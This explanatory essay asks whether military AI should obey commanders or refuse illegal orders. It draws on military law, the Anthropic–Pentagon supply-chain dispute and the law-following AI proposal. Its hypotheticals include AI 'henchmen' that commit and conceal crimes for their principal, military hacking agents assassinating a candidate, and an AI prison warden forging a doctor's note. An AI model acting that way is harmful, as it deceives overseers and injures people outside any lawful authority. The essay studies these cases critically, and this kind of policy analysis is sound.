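# Should military AI judge for itself whether an order is lawful?

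## Orders, authority and the soldier's duty to refuse

Armies depend on obedience, and military law makes disobedience a crime. The same law holds soldiers responsible for some of what they do under orders, so a soldier who receives a plainly criminal order should refuse it. If AI systems drive vehicles, fly drones and pass on commands, someone has to decide in advance what they should do when an order may be illegal, or when the person giving it may have no authority to do so.

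Tom Davidson's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the problem with two versions of the same coup. The III Armored Corps consists of self-driving armoured vehicles, drones and robots. Its commander, General Rennick, directs it through an AI that can assign every machine its task without any human physically taking part. He tells the AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government. He then orders it to send the corps to Washington, secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse the crowds gathering to protest.

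In the other version Rennick gives the same order and backs it with a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a Justice Department office whose legal opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. The memo comes through verified channels, so the AI has no reason to think it is forged. According to the memo, the deployment would be lawful under the Insurrection Act, the group of statutes that lets a US president use troops at home. The AI judges the legal reasoning unsound, and apart from the memo it has no evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It does not know that the head of the OLC is a recent appointee and an associate of Rennick's. If the AI complies, it may carry out a coup that the Supreme Court would call illegal, but if it refuses, it puts its own reading of the law above that of the office with the authority to interpret it. No army has such a corps today,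 though Davidson thinks such scenarios may arise within ten years.

### Three questions inside one order

Rennick's order combines three questions that lawyers can treat separately: whether the act is lawful, whether he may order it, and whether the legal basis he claims is valid.

Some acts are unlawful whatever the rank of the person who orders them, and troops must not carry them out. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual gives the example of an order to fire on the shipwrecked. *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), The Orders Project's collection for lawyers who advise troops, reprints the passage along with the main statutes and court rules.

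Whether a person has the authority to give an order is a separate question. A command claim is a person's or body's assertion that it has the legal authority to give a force its orders. One such claim failed in the litigation over the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where a soldier convicted of using a military working dog to frighten detainees argued that he had acted under orders. The appeal judges found no evidence of an order to use dogs in that way. They added that the order he alleged would have been unlawful because it would not have come from a competent authority.

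An order for an ordinary act from the usual officer can also be unlawful because it rests on an emergency or a succession to office that has not legally occurred. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to willfully use the Army to execute the laws, except where the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, as Congress does in the Insurrection Act. Soldiers clearing a street on their colonel's orders might therefore be acting criminally one day and lawfully the next, if the president validly invoked the Insurrection Act in between. Orders given in the name of an acting president are similarly unlawful if the elected president is alive, in office and able to serve. Such problems also arise in practice, as they did when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in 2024.

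Whether an order has a legal basis often settles whether the officer giving it has the authority to do so. A corps commander has no power of his own to occupy the capital and can acquire it only through a valid decision by somebody above him. The OLC memo changes neither Rennick's rank nor the acts he orders, such as jamming Congress. It adds a claimed legal basis, but an incomplete one. Under the Insurrection Act, the decision belongs to the president, who must also issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. A legal opinion that a deployment would be lawful is not that decision. The AI in Davidson's scenario therefore has two separate reasons for doubt. The legal reasoning looks bad to it, and it has no evidence that the president made the decision. If Rennick also supplied a document purporting to show that decision, the AI's only remaining reason for doubt would be its opinion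 of the legal argument.

All three questions concern legality, which is conformity with valid law. Legitimacy is rightful authority, and people may judge it by wider standards such as fair process and accountability. An order can have either one without the other. In another of Davidson's cases, set further in the future, thousands of officers each direct a slice of a fully automated US military. An AI receives an order to consolidate the whole force under a single terminal, from which one person, or a thief, could command everything. The order has full legal authority, but one may still doubt that anybody should hold such power. In a self-coup, someone who lawfully holds office seizes power that the office does not carry. That person often exploits the same difference between legality and legitimacy, since the early steps may be legal.

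Captain Lawrence Rockwood, a US Army officer in Haiti in 1994, thought that his command was wrong to put its own security ahead of inspecting the national penitentiary. He went to inspect it himself, and a court-martial convicted him. Many people would agree that he was morally right, but under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rules for military trials, a soldier's conscience, religion or personal philosophy cannot excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order. An AI built on the soldier's model would therefore judge only whether an order was lawful, and would have no grounds to refuse a lawful order to build the single terminal.

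### What the law asks of human soldiers

A soldier's basic duty is to obey. Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal statute that governs US service members, makes it an offence to willfully disobey a superior commissioned officer's lawful command. The maximum penalty is death in time of war, and a dishonorable discharge and five years' confinement at other times. Article 92 covers failure to obey general orders and regulations, punishable by up to two years' confinement, and other lawful orders, punishable by up to six months.

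The word "lawful" appears in each of these offences, but a soldier has little room to dispute an order's lawfulness on the spot. Under the Manual, an order to perform a military duty "may be inferred to be lawful", and a subordinate who disobeys it does so at his peril. A military judge decides afterwards whether it was lawful. This presumption dates back at least to the Army's manual of 1949, which military judges quoted in the *Opinion of the Court* in an early case about the command of a Lieutenant Bias. The Law of War Manual goes further and frees subordinates from having to screen their superiors' orders for doubtful points of law.

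The presumption gives way when an order is patently illegal, such as one to commit a crime. Military lawyers call such an order manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding, so obeying it is no defence. Under the American version of the test, Rule 916(d) of the Manual, acting under orders is a defence unless the soldier knew the orders were illegal or a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. In the leading case, a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of 22 premeditated murders at My Lai in Vietnam. He said he had orders to kill everyone in the village. According to War on the Rocks, the appeal court answered that even the most ignorant man in the Army would have known such an order was illegal.

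International criminal law has a similar test. Under Article 33 of the *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, superior orders are no excuse unless three conditions all hold: the law obliged the person to obey, he was unaware that the order was illegal, and its illegality was not manifest. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is mainly open to people accused of war crimes. The wording was a compromise. According to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*, one camp at the negotiations held that orders could never excuse an international crime, and the court did not address the defence until its Al Hassan judgment, which gave it three pages.

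Together, the US rules treat a soldier's mistake of refusing a lawful order (false refusal) very differently from the mistake of carrying out an unlawful one (false obedience).

| The order was | A soldier who obeys | A soldier who refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lawful | has a full justification | commits an offence |
| unlawful, but not obviously so | has a defence, unless he actually knew | escapes conviction only if a judge later agrees with him |
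| manifestly unlawful | has no defence | can point to the order's patent illegality |

The awkward cases are all in the middle row. There the law excuses a soldier who wrongly obeys, while one who refuses risks imprisonment if a judge later finds the order lawful. Even the "duty to refuse" is more limited than the phrase suggests. The Law of War Manual says troops must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. But as a writer for Lawfare points out, the Uniform Code has no offence of failing to disobey an unlawful order, however strong the professional norm may be. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order to kill instead risks prosecution for the killing itself.

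The law tilts toward obedience because soldiers have little legal training and often little time, and an army could not function if its members disputed the legality of every command. The Law of War Manual reflects this by limiting the duty to refuse when the subordinate is not competent to evaluate whether an order breaks the rule. It is far from obvious that an AI able to read every relevant statute before it moves a vehicle deserves the same allowance. The answer depends on how good its legal judgement is.

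### The gap over who holds command

The standard examples of manifestly unlawful orders involve killing people who cannot defend themselves, but a coup may involve no such killing. Soldiers can lawfully drive to a city, guard a building or control a crowd. In a coup, these same acts are criminal because of who sent the soldiers and on what grounds, and the doctrine gives much less guidance about that.

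An officer must have authority to give an order, whether from law, regulation, the custom of the service or another order. The Court of Military Appeals once listed lack of authority among the many things that can make an order invalid, and added that an order valid on its face may still be illegal because it stems from an unlawful command higher up. An order is therefore invalid if the officer's claim to command is invalid, but the soldier has no way of finding out whether it is. The Law of War Manual lets him presume, absent specific knowledge to the contrary, that his orders "have been lawfully issued". A comment attached to Rule 916(d) suggests that a judge might not make the final decision on lawfulness where the only dispute is whether the person giving the order really held a certain position at the time. That would cover an impostor, or a general dismissed the day before, but Rennick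 is a general and does hold the post.

Soldiers who have refused orders because they doubted the basis of a deployment have failed in court. In *United States v. New* (2001), a soldier had refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission to Macedonia. The judge ruled the insignia order lawful and declined to rule on the president's decision to send troops, treating it as a political question outside the courts' reach. In *United States v. Huet-Vaughn* (1995), which arose from the Gulf War, the appeal court upheld a judge's refusal to hear evidence on the legality of the deployment. It also confined the duty to disobey to positive acts that are crimes "so manifestly beyond the legal power or discretion of the commander" as to leave no rational doubt. The case most directly about who held command was that of Terry Lakin, an Army doctor who refused to deploy because he doubted Barack Obama's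 stated birthplace and therefore his eligibility to be president. It left the appeal system before any ruling. Lakin was wrong on the facts, and his case shows the danger of soldiers judging for themselves who holds command.

Article 94, on mutiny and sedition, is the article closest to the Rennick case. Joining with others in revolt to overthrow lawful civil authority is sedition, and a service member who fails to do his utmost to suppress a sedition in his presence, or to report one he has reason to believe is under way, can face the death penalty. But refusing orders together with others, with intent to override lawful military authority, is mutiny, which is also punishable by death. A captain in a human version of Rennick's corps who recognized the coup would have a duty to resist it. If he mistook a lawful emergency deployment for a coup and brought his company out against it, he might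 be tried for mutiny. The article doesn't help him tell which situation he is in. An OLC memo would make it even harder, and the Orders Project sourcebook lists the effect of Justice Department opinions on an order's lawfulness among the questions an adviser must work through.

Even restating the uncontroversial part of the duty has become a political fight in the United States. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democratic lawmakers with military or intelligence backgrounds released a 90-second video telling troops that they can refuse illegal orders. They named no specific order. At the time, officials and allies were questioning the legality of US strikes on suspected drug boats, and courts were hearing challenges to National Guard deployments in Democratic-led cities, according to Cole (2026), *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid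 to punish Mark Kelly*. President Trump called the video sedition "punishable by DEATH", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly on 5 January, according to Military Times' *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Kelly's punishment for unlawful orders video* (2026). In February a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and Judge Richard Leon barred the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while his lawsuit continues. At the appeal hearing in May, two of the three judges remarked that the service academies teach what Kelly had said. The government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey lawful orders but argued that he had meant to counsel disobedience, according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said 'disobey lawful orders'*. The injunction still stood in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked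 From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026). The case concerns a retired officer's freedom of speech, so even a final ruling for Kelly would not settle which orders a serving soldier should refuse.

### What full automation removes

With doctrine this thin, much of the protection against a Rennick has come from the number of people he would need. A general who wants to seize the Capitol needs drivers, gunners, signallers and junior officers, and any of them may balk, stall, ask for the order in writing or telephone someone. They need not be right about the law. It may be enough that many of them find the order strange. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this point in an interview quoted in Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026). He said that constitutional protections within the military depend on people who, one hopes,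 would disobey illegal orders, and that fully autonomous weapons may not preserve those protections. Anthropic was then resisting Pentagon pressure to drop its limits on autonomous drone swarms and the mass surveillance of Americans.

In Davidson's scenario those people are gone, and one system decides for the whole corps. The legal duties go with them, since the Uniform Code binds "any person subject to this chapter" and Article 33 concerns the criminal responsibility of a person. Whatever the AI does when Rennick's order arrives will follow from how somebody designed and trained it beforehand. A designer could leave it as indifferent to the law as a rifle, but Davidson observes that such a system, unlike a rifle, could also learn military doctrine and judge when an order should stand. Four positions on what it should do have emerged:

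- The AI should obey the chain of command, and the job of stopping unlawful orders should stay with the people and institutions around it.
- The AI should judge legality for itself and refuse illegal orders whoever gives them, which is one way of building the law-following AI that O'Keefe and co-authors propose in *Law-Following AI*.
- The AI should refuse illegal orders but practise deference on what counts as illegal, acting on the conclusions of courts or authorised legal officers even where its own reasoning points the other way.
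- The AI should refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, while armed forces keep enough people in command posts that no general can move a corps without them.

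## The case for obeying the chain of command

An AI built to obey the chain of command would verify the identity of the commander giving an order and then carry the order out. Lawyers could advise the commander beforehand and courts could try him afterwards, but the software would not itself judge whether the order was lawful. People who favour this design may care a good deal about the law, but they think humans should be the ones to apply it.

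### Why leave legality to people

One argument comes from the theory of civilian control. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, argued in *Armed Servants* (2003) that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. Officers may know far more than a president about whether a war can be won, and they should tell him so. But the people whom voters chose and can remove should decide how much risk the country takes. If officers obeyed only the decisions they thought sound, voters would have little control over war, even if the officers were usually right. By the same reasoning, an AI that forecast campaigns better than any general would have no more right than the general to overrule the president.

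Obeying illegal orders is harder to justify than obeying unwise ones, because a president's power to command comes from law. The civilians' right to be wrong would have to include being wrong about the law until a court corrects them. This is defensible, since lawyers disagree in good faith about what statutes such as the Insurrection Act permit, and judges have declined to let individual soldiers litigate the basis of a deployment. But the right belongs to civilian leaders, and a corps commander shares in it only while he is carrying out their decisions. If General Rennick sent his machines to the Capitol on his own initiative, he would be violating the principle that is supposed to secure his AI's obedience.

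A force must also be predictable in war. A commander who sends one unit to hold a bridge while another crosses it needs to know that both will act. If a human gunner refuses, an officer can replace him, whereas a thousand vehicles running the same model might all refuse at once for the same mistaken reason. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At a hearing in that case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But if nobody can see inside the model, nobody can confirm that it will obey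 either. A commander needs to know in advance when the system will refuse, which he might learn from a narrow, published rule.

Obedience also keeps responsibility with the person who gives the order. If Rennick's AI simply executes his instructions, he can't tell a court-martial that the software reviewed his plan and found it lawful. The threat of a trial gives him a reason to be careful. That threat is weakest in a coup, because a general who wins may control the prosecutors and courts that would have tried him.

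Another argument for obedience is that unelected private companies build the leading AI models. If a company trains its model to refuse certain orders, its staff have in effect decided what the armed forces of a democracy may do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, made a version of this complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He objected to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a strong argument against a vendor's veto, but it doesn't show that the AI should never refuse, because Congress or the Pentagon could write the refusal rule instead.

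### The break with Anthropic

The US government has acted on most of these arguments. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

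The next day Hegseth announced he would exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain. In a social media post he accused the company of seeking "veto power" over the military's operational decisions. The judges later quoted that phrase in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

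Under Secretary Emil Michael gave most of the official reasons. Besides the refused contract term, he cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this left him unsure whether the company might make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

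Anthropic's two limits differed from a rule against illegal orders because both could rule out uses that are lawful, or that government lawyers believe to be lawful. Taken literally, "all lawful uses" would not oblige any system to carry out an illegal order, but the phrase does not specify who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first, and the vendor might never learn of the order.

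Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's record as "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she found the designation before her both invalid under its statute and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy.

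The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case ran. It gave more weight to the Pentagon's control over vital technology during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The outcomes differed partly because the statutes are worded differently. The statute in the California case concerned the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

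Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into the model. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the majority also cited times when Claude had refused government users' requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

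That reasoning applies to much more than autonomous weapons and surveillance. A model trained to refuse orders it judged illegal might also "fail to engage", and its maker's good intentions would not be a defense. A court might treat refusals differently if the Pentagon had asked for or agreed to them. But a vendor that built a law-following AI on its own initiative would now risk exclusion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson raised a similar worry in her dissent. She read the Act as aimed at subversive and deceptive conduct, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

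Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials backed the request, arguing that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it because, in three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

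### The June memorandum and the missing directive

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were running, President Trump turned the policy behind them into a general instruction. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the military and intelligence agencies to make sure that no company could disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system their people depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring took the termination order to be aimed at vendors that want to limit how the government uses their products.

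Trump also kept commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that the use of AI respects civil liberties and the law. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as clear lines of accountability "under the Constitutional chain of command".

The text leaves more room for refusal than the politics around it might suggest. It requires AI systems to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape their internal behaviour toward given objectives, but the same sentence requires them to comply with applicable laws. A refusal rule that the government itself chose could satisfy both. Trump did not say what the system should do when a commander's order conflicts with the law.

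The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, might have provided an answer. The current version, from 2023, requires that systems let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update it so that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant and called for an update to the definitions.

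The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can't say whether it would have an AI refuse an illegal order, or how it would have the AI recognise its commander. Trump also ordered a classified annex on the same timetable, which may contain part of the answer.

The Pentagon has meanwhile kept developing the forces that the directive is meant to govern. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The next day the Army's acting secretary ordered the service to create autonomous units in armour, aviation and other branches, and to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The project's leaders have since set near-term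 deadlines for the new command in an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Amodei's objection and the reply

Leaving people to judge whether an order is lawful works only if they can act on that judgement. Amodei objects that with fully autonomous weapons, there would be no soldiers to disobey an illegal order.

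The Pentagon says publicly that a human stays in charge. In April it revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and to acknowledge that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about the revision, an official said that the department keeps a human "in the loop" for critical decisions and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision" (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV). Even if the department keeps to this, it doesn't answer Amodei's point, because the human in the loop during Rennick's coup would be Rennick himself.

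A better reply is that a soldier's refusal differs from a company's. A soldier who disobeys has sworn an oath, acts for himself and risks prison if he is wrong. A company that trains refusal into a model decides for every machine at once, and none of its employees will face a court-martial for it. Michael celebrated the September ruling on these grounds, writing that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", as MeriTalk reported. He has a point about companies, but it has much less force against a refusal rule that Congress debated and enacted, and it offers no replacement for the soldiers whose absence worries Amodei.

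Supporters of obedience can add that disobedient armies endanger elected governments, since soldiers who reject their government's orders sometimes do so to overthrow it. If a general used an automated corps to attempt a coup, the machines would stop when the president told them to, provided that their designers had ranked the president's orders above the general's and that the message got through. Human armies can't match this advantage, because troops might stay loyal to the general who had led them for years. The ranking gives no protection against a self-coup, in which the president sends the order.

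### When two people claim command

An AI that must obey its commander still has to work out who its commander is. The White House memorandum defines "chain of command" as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Both phrases set legal tests. Trump may have meant officials to apply the definition when they choose and configure a system. But if two people send conflicting orders to a system in the field, something has to decide which of them is properly designated.

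This could happen under the US Constitution without anyone clearly being in the wrong. Under Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president immediately becomes acting president. The president can reclaim his powers by declaring in writing that he is able to serve. If the vice president and cabinet repeat their declaration within four days, Congress decides. Scholars generally think the vice president stays in charge during those four days, but the president could use the amendment's wording to argue otherwise.

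Suppose that on the second day the president orders an automated corps to Washington and the vice president orders it to stay in its barracks. Both orders call for ordinary acts, and either would be valid from the rightful commander in chief. The AI can't obey both, and being willing to obey doesn't help it choose. It was supposed to leave legal questions to people, but the people disagree about who is the rightful commander in chief.

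Designers can try to replace the legal question with a technical one, so that the AI obeys whoever holds valid credentials. Each commander would sign orders with a secret cryptographic key, perhaps stored on a physical token. The AI would check the signature against a certificate, a digital record that ties the key to a particular post. It would then check that the issuer had not revoked the certificate and that the post had the authority to give this kind of order. If every check passed, the AI would comply.

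Such a system would stop impostors and forged messages. It would also stop a general dismissed the day before, as long as the issuer had revoked his certificate promptly. The AI wouldn't have to inquire into a president's birthplace, as the Army doctor Terry Lakin did. But a valid signature proves only that someone with the key sent the order, not that he was entitled to the key. Rennick does command his corps, so he would pass every check unless the system also limited what a corps commander may order without a decision from above.

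In their dispute, the president and vice president would fight for control of the office that issues and revokes certificates. The vice president would tell its director to revoke the president's certificate. The president would dismiss the director and appoint another, who would revoke the vice president's. Each side would say that the other had no power to give such instructions. The director would then have to decide who was lawfully in command, a question the certificates were meant to remove, and the side he chose would get the whole corps. In a human army, thousands of officers would each have to make that choice.

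Designers could also write a rule for conflicts between valid credentials, but any simple rule would favour somebody.

| When valid credentials conflict, the AI | Who gains |
| --- | --- |
| follows the most recent order | whoever can keep transmitting |
| follows the side that first revoked the other's credentials | whoever strikes first, which may well be the plotter |
| follows the higher office | nobody, if both claim the same office |
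| halts until someone settles the dispute | anyone who benefits from a paralysed army, including a foreign enemy |

Spreading the issuing power among several offices would make the system harder to capture. If three offices out of five had to approve any change, someone trying to seize command would need three allies instead of one. If four had to approve, any two honest offices could block him, but any two obstructive offices could also stop a lawful president from removing a disloyal general. A president planning a self-coup might also appoint the heads of all five offices. Giving the issuing power to the vendor would avoid that problem but would restore the veto that Hegseth and Trump set out to abolish.

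Those who favour obedience can fairly answer that identifying the commander is a far smaller task than reviewing every order he gives. People rarely dispute who is in command, and Congress could name in advance a body whose ruling the AI must accept when they do. The AI would then need very little legal judgement of its own. But it would have to refuse a person with valid credentials whenever that body ruled against him, and its obedience would depend on somebody's legal conclusion about who may command.

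## The case for AI that refuses illegal orders

Even an obedient AI needs some law to work out who its commander is. Designers could go further and have it check whether orders are legal and refuse illegal ones, even from its rightful commander. Cullen O'Keefe, who then worked at OpenAI, sketched such a system in 2022 in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Much AI safety research aimed to make AI do what its user intends, but O'Keefe worried that a user may intend a crime. His system would check its plans against a defined set of laws. If unsure, it would ask a human or automated legal adviser how a fair tribunal that knew all the facts would rule.

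By 2025 O'Keefe was research director at the Institute for Law & AI and had developed the idea with three other legal scholars, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. In *Law-Following AI*, published in the Fordham Law Review, they argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and, in high-stakes settings, require people to build agents that obey them. They think the case is strongest where an agent exercises government power, and they leave the question open for most private uses. Earlier legal scholars had often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Language models can read a statute without that translation, but they may not apply it accurately.

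The law today binds persons, so strictly speaking an AI cannot break it. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter version of their argument written for Lawfare, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) compared telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow or a rock to do so. They propose a new legal category, the "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. An AI agent fits this category better than a rock does because it can read a rule and change its behaviour accordingly.

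Many crimes also require a guilty state of mind, which a machine may not have. Lawmakers could let courts infer one from the AI's behaviour, or they could define the breach by the act alone. The second option is simpler for a military system, because an army that doesn't want its drones to fire on peaceful protesters needs to know whether they will fire, regardless of any intent.

### Henchmen and the fear of punishment

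O'Keefe and his co-authors worry about an alternative they call an AI henchman, an AI agent that is loyal to its principal (the person on whose behalf it acts) and treats law only as a risk to that principal. A henchman can be cautious, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because he could lose his cargo in a traffic stop. But it will commit a crime if doing so serves its principal and the risk is small enough.

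An AI might also make a better accomplice than a human. It has no reason to trade testimony for a plea bargain, and its principal may be able to erase its memory. It might even hide the crime from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

In 1897, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because it helps him predict what will happen to him. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described a different attitude, the internal point of view. Someone who takes it treats a rule as a guide to what he should do and a standard for judging what others do, whether or not he thinks the rule morally right. O'Keefe and his co-authors claim only that designers can make an AI behave as though it held this attitude, not that it could really hold it. Every society has some people who treat the law as Holmes's bad man does, but nobody has to build or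 deploy an AI that does.

The difference matters most in government, where punishment restrains many officials. The law professor Jack Goldsmith called the threat of criminal sanctions for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". *Law-Following AI* illustrates what happens without this check in a story set in 2032. President Palmer is trailing Senator Stephens in several swing states, and polls suggest she would do much better against his running mate. Through an AI adviser that can pass orders down the chain of command, she tells a team of military hacking agents to kill Stephens. The agents look up his travel plans, take over his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off the Mackinac Bridge. They copy the coding style of a foreign hacking group to hide who did it.

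Palmer herself might escape prosecution. In *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. The dissenting justices feared that this would cover orders to the military, though some lawyers dispute that reading. The killing would still be murder, so human commandos would have a duty to refuse and could go to prison if they didn't, whereas the hacking agents would face no such penalty.

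Palmer may be immune, which weakens the argument that the prospect of a trial will keep commanders careful. With human soldiers, the threat of prosecution can also deter the people who carry out the order. An AI that only obeys removes those people, so another check has to replace them. That check could be built into the software, but a government could also keep human officers in the chain of command and prosecute them.

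A soldier who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful risks prison, so the law pushes soldiers toward obedience. An AI has no such punishment to fear, so its designers don't have to give it the same bias and can choose how to weigh the risk of refusing a lawful order against the risk of obeying an unlawful one.

### Agents, companies and governments

An agent can be loyal without obeying unlawful orders. Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an agent has a duty to follow only lawful instructions. If he promises in a contract to do something unlawful, that promise is unenforceable, and he is personally liable if he keeps it. The principal, the person he acts for, therefore loses nothing he was entitled to when the agent refuses an unlawful order. O'Keefe and his co-authors take these rules as a reason to design AI that puts the law above its principal.

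This supports the proposal only partly, because an agent can have no duty to obey an order without having a duty to refuse it. A human agent must refuse to commit a crime because criminal law binds him personally. Criminal law won't bind an AI in that way until a legislature makes the AI a legal actor. Military law also gives subordinates less room to refuse than agency law does. The article uses agency law as a guide and doesn't propose applying all of it to AI.

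Companies and governments offer a closer parallel because people designed them too. American states charter corporations for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, though they consider this an extreme remedy. Directors breach their duty to a company if they deliberately make it break the law, and they must also monitor for violations by others.

The US government has comparable safeguards. The Constitution divides power between branches, requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and lets Congress remove officials for serious misconduct. People with felony convictions generally can't join the armed forces. Lawmakers built some resistance to lawbreaking into these institutions without waiting for them to break the law, and O'Keefe and his co-authors want lawmakers to do the same for AI agents.

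Companies and governments still break the law, and their safeguards work mostly through people, such as a director who fears losing her job or a soldier who balks at an order. If a government replaces those people with software, it may lose what restrained it. The parallel therefore explains why lawmakers should care how AI officials behave, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one that behaves well.

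### The AI prison warden

*Law-Following AI* gives a second example, in which a prisoner in an American state needs daily medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to punish him as a warning to others, and forges a note in which the prison doctor tells the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner calls his lawyer to seek an emergency court order, but the lawyer can't return the call until the next day, when his eyesight has already been permanently damaged.

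The Eighth Amendment forbids prison officials from deliberately interfering with treatment a doctor has prescribed. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights. The example assumes that nobody can sue the state itself. But states commonly agree to pay damages awarded against their staff, so the prisoner will probably receive compensation.

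Now suppose an AI runs the prison by sending instructions to the staff, and it forges the note. The prisoner suffers the same injury but has nobody to sue. Section 1983 applies only to a "person", so the AI owes no damages and the state has none to pay on its behalf. The medical staff aren't liable either, because the AI deceived them.

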